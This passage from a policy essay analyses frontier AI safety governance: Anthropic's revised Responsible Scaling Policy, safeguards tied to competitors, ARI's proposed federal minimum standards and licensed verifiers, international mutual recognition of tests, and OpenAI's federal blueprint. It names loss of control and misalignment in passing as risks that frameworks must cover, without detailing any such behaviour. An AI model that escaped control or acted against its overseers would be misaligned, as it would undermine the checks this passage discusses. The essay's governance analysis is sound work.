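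Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new disclosures. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models used only inside the company. A separate public roadmap sets safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as firm commitments. If an argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

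Some critics objected mainly because they had expected the policy to bind Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, one reader replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

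Chris Painter of METR welcomed the risk reports, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect in which Anthropic, without a clear line, could accept a little more danger each time. Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They became more positive because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

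On the five-part test, Anthropic improved disclosure but weakened the consequences of failure, since it can now report publicly that a model's risk is high and still release it. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a poor reason for this change, because Anthropic already had a sensible way to handle it, which was to apply the safeguards when in doubt. Competition is a stronger reason, but it depends on the claim that the world is safer if Anthropic stays at the frontier, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge that neutrally.

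Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause even when its policy does not require it to. But when pausing is optional, outsiders cannot check the company's compliance as they could if it were required.

Smaller changes can matter as much as a dropped promise. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic changed the matching security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not warrant protection against them. In July 2026 it clarified that a model does not cross its threshold for automated research if overall AI progress stays steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is close to the doubling the policy describes, so whether the threshold applies could depend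 on the exact wording.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if others did not match them, but that the 2026 policy begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them in certain circumstances.

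The current version describes three of these. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work as needed to contain the risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their safeguards or delay. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

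These clauses are better than permission to copy the weakest company because they can also raise safeguards, but the evidence they need is hard to get. Suppose two companies both have strong safeguards, and each would keep them if it were 90% sure that the other had them too. If each is only 70% sure, neither is bound to keep them. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could partly solve this problem by confirming that their safeguards meet the same level, without revealing how they work.

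Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor need more control, since a mistaken judgement about the competitor would immediately increase the risk. OpenAI's policy already requires the company to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A standard could also require the company to name the competing model and give its evidence to a regulator. The relaxation could end after 90 days unless an outside body agreed it was still justified. Without an end date, two companies could each lower their safeguards in response to the other and never raise them again.

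### Fixed outcomes with changing methods

Rules can combine firmness and flexibility by fixing the result a developer must achieve and updating the test methods on a schedule. The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images works partly like this. A provider needs reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent foreseeable misuse. The law lists filters, refusal training and abuse detection as examples, and their adequacy depends partly on the current state of the art.

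Whoever updates or interprets the test methods could weaken such a rule without changing the outcome it requires. A committee might adopt an easier test and present it as a technical improvement. Outsiders could notice this if testers ran both the old and new methods on the same models. If three models failed the old test but passed the new one, the committee would have to explain why the old results were wrong or adjust the threshold.

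Anthropic's policy shows the danger of leaving assessment methods completely open. For future models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. It accepts that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

### A legal floor under company frameworks

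In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the US government set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. Developers would still write the frameworks themselves. The rules would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending condition would exempt most small companies.

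Each framework would cover weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer would have to explain its tests and why they are sufficient, and set thresholds in terms of test results or model behaviour. The regulator could add areas of risk but not remove any of these five.

The government would update the standards regularly, and no update could lower the safety margin. Technical rules could still become less demanding if research showed that a simpler safeguard worked as well. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved the dispute. Officials could also order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

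The regulator could weaken this system by setting the first minimum standard too low, because the rule against backsliding would then preserve an inadequate standard. A company might also lower the starting point for everyone by weakening its own framework before the standards are set, since ARI wants them to draw partly on developers' published commitments. People could see this by comparing successive frameworks in the public catalogue that ARI proposes. Congress could let the system lapse after nine years, though a government review would come first.

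### Licensed private verifiers

ARI would let the government license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer followed its framework. Only the government could judge whether the framework itself was good enough. This would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which a company can pass by following a framework that commits it to little.

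At first, the government would do all the examinations. Once there were enough qualified firms, the government and a licensed firm chosen by the developer would each examine the developer once for every area of risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one firm and the government would assign another, while government staff would still do some of the work.

A second examination is useful only if it can catch faults that the first one misses. If each examiner misses a serious fault 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If both use the same flawed test, they could both miss it close to 30% of the time. A regulator should therefore assign a firm that uses different methods from the one the developer chose.

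Developers could weaken the system by choosing lenient firms, and firms could become lenient to win business. To prevent this, ARI would send all fees through a government fund, rotate the examiners and limit the share of a firm's revenue that comes from one developer. The limit would have to suit the market. A firm that examined only five developers and earned the same from each would get 20% of its revenue from each, so it could not meet a 15% limit. Large differences between two examiners' findings would prompt a review, which is probably the best way to notice a lenient firm.

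Legislators could also weaken the system by protecting private verifiers from lawsuits. ARI would allow some protection while the government did the main examination, but would reduce it once the public relied on the verifiers.

Khan questions whether a private market is necessary. The United States has about five frontier developers, so government examiners might start sooner than private firms and be harder to influence. Private firms make more sense if the number of models and internal uses grows beyond what the government can handle.

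### Mutual recognition of test results

Under mutual recognition, authorities in different countries accept tests done under one another's rules. This could remove much of the duplicate work, and it would simplify the requirements without weakening them if every authority wanted the same measurement anyway.

Mutual recognition is safer if authorities accept each other's test results but make their own decisions. Suppose a British laboratory finds that a model completes 40% of a set of cyberattacks. A European regulator could accept that figure without repeating the test and still require stronger safeguards because its own threshold is 30%. If it had to accept Britain's approval of the model, Britain's threshold would apply in Europe too.

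The most lenient laboratory could weaken the scheme, because developers would have a reason to go there first. Other authorities could detect this by repeating a random sample of tests and publishing how often the results differed. They would also need the right to stop recognising a laboratory.

Khan calls shared audit standards "double-edged". They reduce duplicate work, but they also give companies a single text to influence. Under ARI's plan for the American states, complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. An international agreement could use the same safeguard so that countries with stricter rules would not have to weaken them.

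### Where OpenAI's federal blueprint is firm and loose

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law for frontier AI that would build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, give a larger role to the government's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), and override state laws on the same risks. Khan's provision-by-provision reading shows that the proposal is much firmer on who must act than on what happens afterwards.

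| Part of the requirement | Where the blueprint is firm | Where it is loose |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Names cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, misalignment and AI that speeds up its own development | No agreed way to measure several of these; CAISI would develop methods with the companies |
| Threshold | Covers only the most capable models | Does not define "severe risk" or set the level at which a model is covered |
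| Disclosure | Companies publish frameworks, reports and their response to CAISI's findings | Companies choose what to redact, and nobody is named to settle disputes |
| Who checks | CAISI evaluates models before release; large developers have a yearly independent audit | The developer hires the auditor, who checks compliance with rules that include its own framework |
| Failure | Penalties for breaking the rules; no blanket protection from liability | CAISI cannot block a release, and the standard for liability is undefined |

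Some provisions would be fairly easy to put into law. Legislators can copy whistleblower protections from existing statutes, and the government can refuse to buy untested models because it controls its own purchasing. Incident reporting may take longer. Khan notes that a 2022 American law on cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

The deadline for CAISI's evaluation is the weakest point. If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months and CAISI can evaluate one a month. CAISI would receive an average of 2.5 models a month, and developers would release 60% of them without a finished evaluation. This could happen without any company breaking a rule, and Congress could cause it by cutting CAISI's budget. Khan suggests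 a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. A public count of missed deadlines would show whether the evaluations had become a formality.

Timing also matters, because Congress could override the state laws at once, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. In the meantime, developers would be free of duties that already apply, such as those in California, with no working federal evaluation to replace them. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until CAISI had published the matching test and used it on several models.

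Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse a release if the model failed its tests. It is firmer on the consequences of failure than OpenAI's blueprint is, or than Anthropic's own policy has been since February.
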